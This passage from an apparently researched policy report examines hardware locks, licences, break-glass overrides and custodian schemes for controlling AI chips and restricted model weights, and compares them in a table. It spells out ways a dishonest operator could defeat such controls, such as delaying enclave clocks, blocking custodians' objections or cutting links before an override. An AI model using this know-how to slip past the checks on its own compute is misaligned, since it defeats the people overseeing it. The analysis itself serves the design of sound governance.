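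Power failures also cause problems for prepaid schemes. Under the 2024 design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence, but it can store others for the restart. In the main version of the 2025 off-switch, a power failure resets each lock to zero, and the lock produces a new random number that the next licence must match. The operator therefore cannot keep spare licences for a restart and must reach the custodians before its chips will work again, perhaps during the same crisis that cut the power.

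### Rules that expire

A renewal can update the rules as well as extend permission. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence state the oldest version of the rules that a chip may follow. If licences last three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Issuing licences more often would shorten this delay but create more work, especially at secret sites. A data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, could bring licences into such a site without letting any data out.

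Aarne and Petrie would make the rules themselves expire. Several major states or blocs would have to sign each new version, which might last three months, or only one month at first so that the states could quickly correct mistakes. If a version expired before the states agreed on another, every chip would lock. The lower threshold for extending old rules would prevent this, but it would risk secret extensions.

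Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies for that risk, none of them complete. The agreement could require more signatures for an extension, but if there were only three blocs and two had to sign, any two could make demands of the third by refusing to sign. Chips could attest that they had installed the new rules and could not revert to the old ones, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. The device that holds each state's signing key could number everything it signed and reject conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that to future research.

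They also consider accepting the veto. Chips used for AI research would stop unless all the major parties agreed, while chips running existing services would continue under a minimum set of fallback rules that nobody could withdraw. Custodians of a restricted model could likewise require unanimous consent to retrain it but let a hospital program that already uses it continue.

A fallback makes a failed renewal less damaging, so states may accept a voting system in which they have no veto. But the minimum it allows has to be large enough to help the operator and small enough to leave the custodians significant control. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could force operators to correct a security flaw in the fallback rules, because operators could continue under the flawed version.

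Such rules apply to everyone equally. Aarne and Petrie also discuss discretionary enforcement, which lets an authority refuse a licence to a particular owner or device. For example, if a government reported 500 chips missing, the others could refuse to license those chips, which would make them useless at a secret site.

To prevent abuse, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. For a restricted model, this would fail if the operator's own government were one of those states, because that government could issue the licence itself. They also say it is harder to prove that a state has not issued a licence than to prove that it has.

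Locks could make cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie imagine two rivals that each value winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping an agreement, and a race that has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both. Breaking the agreement first is then worthwhile only if it gives a state more than a 74 per cent chance of winning, because 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74. A state that had secretly defeated its own locks might reach that figure, because its rival's chips would still be locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement that only checked conduct would probably be more stable, unless a cheating state could win within hours.

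### Approval for named emergencies

Custodians could sign an approval in advance for an emergency named in the agreement, such as an attack on the operator's power grid. When the pandemic made travel uncertain, ICANN similarly stored signatures for later quarters. But unlike a quarter, an attack doesn't begin on a known date, so someone has to declare that it has begun.

If the operator declares the emergency, it can in effect use the approval whenever it likes. If the custodians declare it, the operator has to reach them first and saves only the time they would have spent deliberating. A neutral monitor living at the site could keep the approval in a safe and would need no network, but the operator's soldiers could open the safe. Sensors could report a loss of power automatically, but an operator that wanted to use the model could trigger them by switching off part of its own grid.

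It is easier to limit what a false declaration achieves. An emergency approval might be limited to 48 hours, one site, and a program that repairs software and has no connection to outside networks. Petrie and colleagues describe a permanent version, in which authorities sign a particular workload as safe and chips always allow it. They warn that people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after approving it. Custodians could reduce that risk by replacing the emergency approval every year.

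### Overrides that leave a trace

An emergency override lets the operator act without permission but alerts everyone when it is used. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass" when staff open a patient's records without the usual credentials.

Scafuro (2019), in *Break-glass Encryption*, designed a version for files in cloud storage. A user who has lost her key can ask the storage company to help open her files. If the company opens them without her permission, she can detect this and prove it to others. Scafuro notes that if the key were divided among friends instead, they could combine their shares without leaving a trace. Recovery custodians could also do this with their shares of a model's key.

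One of the simpler devices Scafuro considers is a hardware token that gives out the key once and then stops responding. The owner contacts it regularly, and if it does not answer, she knows someone may have used it. Scafuro rejects this version because one use exposes every file, and develops another that opens files individually and marks them as opened. Scafuro describes the result as impractical and says it is intended to show that such encryption is possible.

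For a model, a similar device in the enclave could hold one 48-hour emergency allowance. Every day the custodians would send it a new random number, and it would sign a statement that the allowance was unused. After an override, it could no longer sign that statement. The operator could delay discovery by cutting the cable first and blaming an outage, but an inspector who later checked the device would find that the allowance had been used. The operator could prevent this only by breaking the device or keeping inspectors out.

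The enclave could wait for a signed receipt from any one of nine custodians before starting the run, so that the notice arrives first. If each custodian had a 60 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others, at least one would answer 99.97 per cent of the time, whereas the six needed for approval would answer only 48 per cent of the time. However, a custodian loyal to the operator might send the receipt and tell nobody. Requiring a receipt from the rival's custodians would prevent this but give them a veto, because they could all refuse.

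Even a notice that nobody can hide may not deter the operator. Scafuro recommends break-glass encryption for well-known companies that would lose customers if caught cheating. A state that expected to win a war by using the model might accept being caught. The other states would have a few hours' warning but could not reverse what the model had done.

### Waiting periods and silence

Custodians could also have a period in which to object. The operator announces a run, and after 24 hours the run goes ahead unless enough custodians have refused. Absent custodians cannot block it, which helps an honest operator with planned work, but the wait is too long for an emergency that lasts minutes.

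A dishonest operator now also benefits when custodians are absent. Suppose that seven of nine custodians oppose a run and four objections would stop it. If each of the seven has a 60 per cent chance of responding in time, the run has a 29 per cent chance of going ahead. If the agreement instead required six approvals, the run could not go ahead, because only two custodians support it.

In Scafuro's scheme, a user's silence is better evidence that she has lost her credentials. When someone asks to open her files, the company alerts her at an address she registered earlier and waits. If she still has her credentials, she can refuse. Others must be able to verify that she did not refuse, or the company could ignore her refusal and claim it never received one.

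A proposal for shared digital money uses silence in a similar way. All three owners must normally sign, but if one fails to answer a challenge in time, the other two can sign without the third. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018) gives 24 hours as an example time limit. The challenge and the answer go through a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard for any one party to block or alter, so two owners cannot easily make the third appear to have vanished.

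This protection does not transfer fully to a model. The money is recorded on the blockchain, so the network can enforce the outcome, but the weights are in an enclave, and the operator controls which messages reach it. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the same scheme, also explains that an operator can delay an enclave's clock readings. The enclave can therefore verify that at least 24 hours have passed, but it cannot rule out that more have. This lets it enforce a waiting period but not an expiry date. The enclave also cannot detect whether the operator has blocked a custodian's objection.

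An agreement should not treat the custodians' silence as consent to a new run while the operator controls the connection to them. A licence also allows the model to run while the custodians are silent, but only for a period they have agreed to in advance.

Dropping custodians who fail to respond carries a further risk. Zhang and colleagues give the example of four people who can act only by majority, so three must agree. If one disappears, the remaining three must all agree, which gives each of them a veto. Changing the requirement to a majority of those three, which is two, removes that veto. If an operator and its rival had each appointed two of four custodians, the operator could stop one of the rival's from responding and then run the model with its own two.

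### Separate custodians for recovery and use

An agreement could give approval and recovery to different groups, as ICANN does with its officers and recovery holders. For example, any three of five custodians might sign approvals for the enclave, while any five of seven others could restore a lost model key. If the approvers lost their signing keys, the encrypted model would still be recoverable.

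The recovery group must not let the operator bypass the approvers. If the group could give the operator the model key directly, the operator could falsely report the key lost and then run the model without approval. The recovery procedure should therefore restore the key only inside an enclave that still requires approval for every run. Neither group should include enough of the operator's allies to form a quorum.

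The approvers' keys also need a backup. In his 2025 paper, Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every key used to sign licences would permanently disable the chips, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The recovery custodians could hold shares of those backups, but a dishonest quorum of them could then sign approvals without the approvers. Giving the shares to a third group instead would reduce this danger, but would mean appointing, checking and replacing more people.

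### The four criteria compared

The table assumes the hardware resists attack. Monthly licences last 30 days, and the override adds one 48-hour emergency allowance to per-query approval.

| Arrangement | Control | Intrusiveness | Availability in a crisis | Intelligence from requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery-only custody | Very low, because the operator has a working key | Low, because inspectors need to see only the backup equipment | High, because the model runs without custodians, though restoring a lost key may take days | Low, because custodians learn little until the operator loses its key |
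| Per-query approval | High, because a refusal takes effect after the current answers, though custodians may misjudge a query's purpose | Very high, because inspectors must check every machine that handles the weights and the site needs a constant connection | Low, because the model stops almost as soon as the connection fails | High, because custodians see when and how often the operator uses the model |
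| Monthly licences | Medium, because custodians can stop the model but may have to wait 30 days | High, because the machines need the same inspections, though not a constant connection | Medium to high, because a 3-day outage has a 10% chance of stopping the model, or none if the operator renews three days early | Low to medium, because one request a month hides daily activity but may reveal planned use |
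| Override with notice | Medium, because custodians can refuse ordinary queries but not the first 48 hours of an emergency | Very high, because inspectors must also check the device that records the override | Medium, because the model can run for 48 hours without approval and then stops | High, because custodians see ordinary queries and also learn when the operator declares an emergency |
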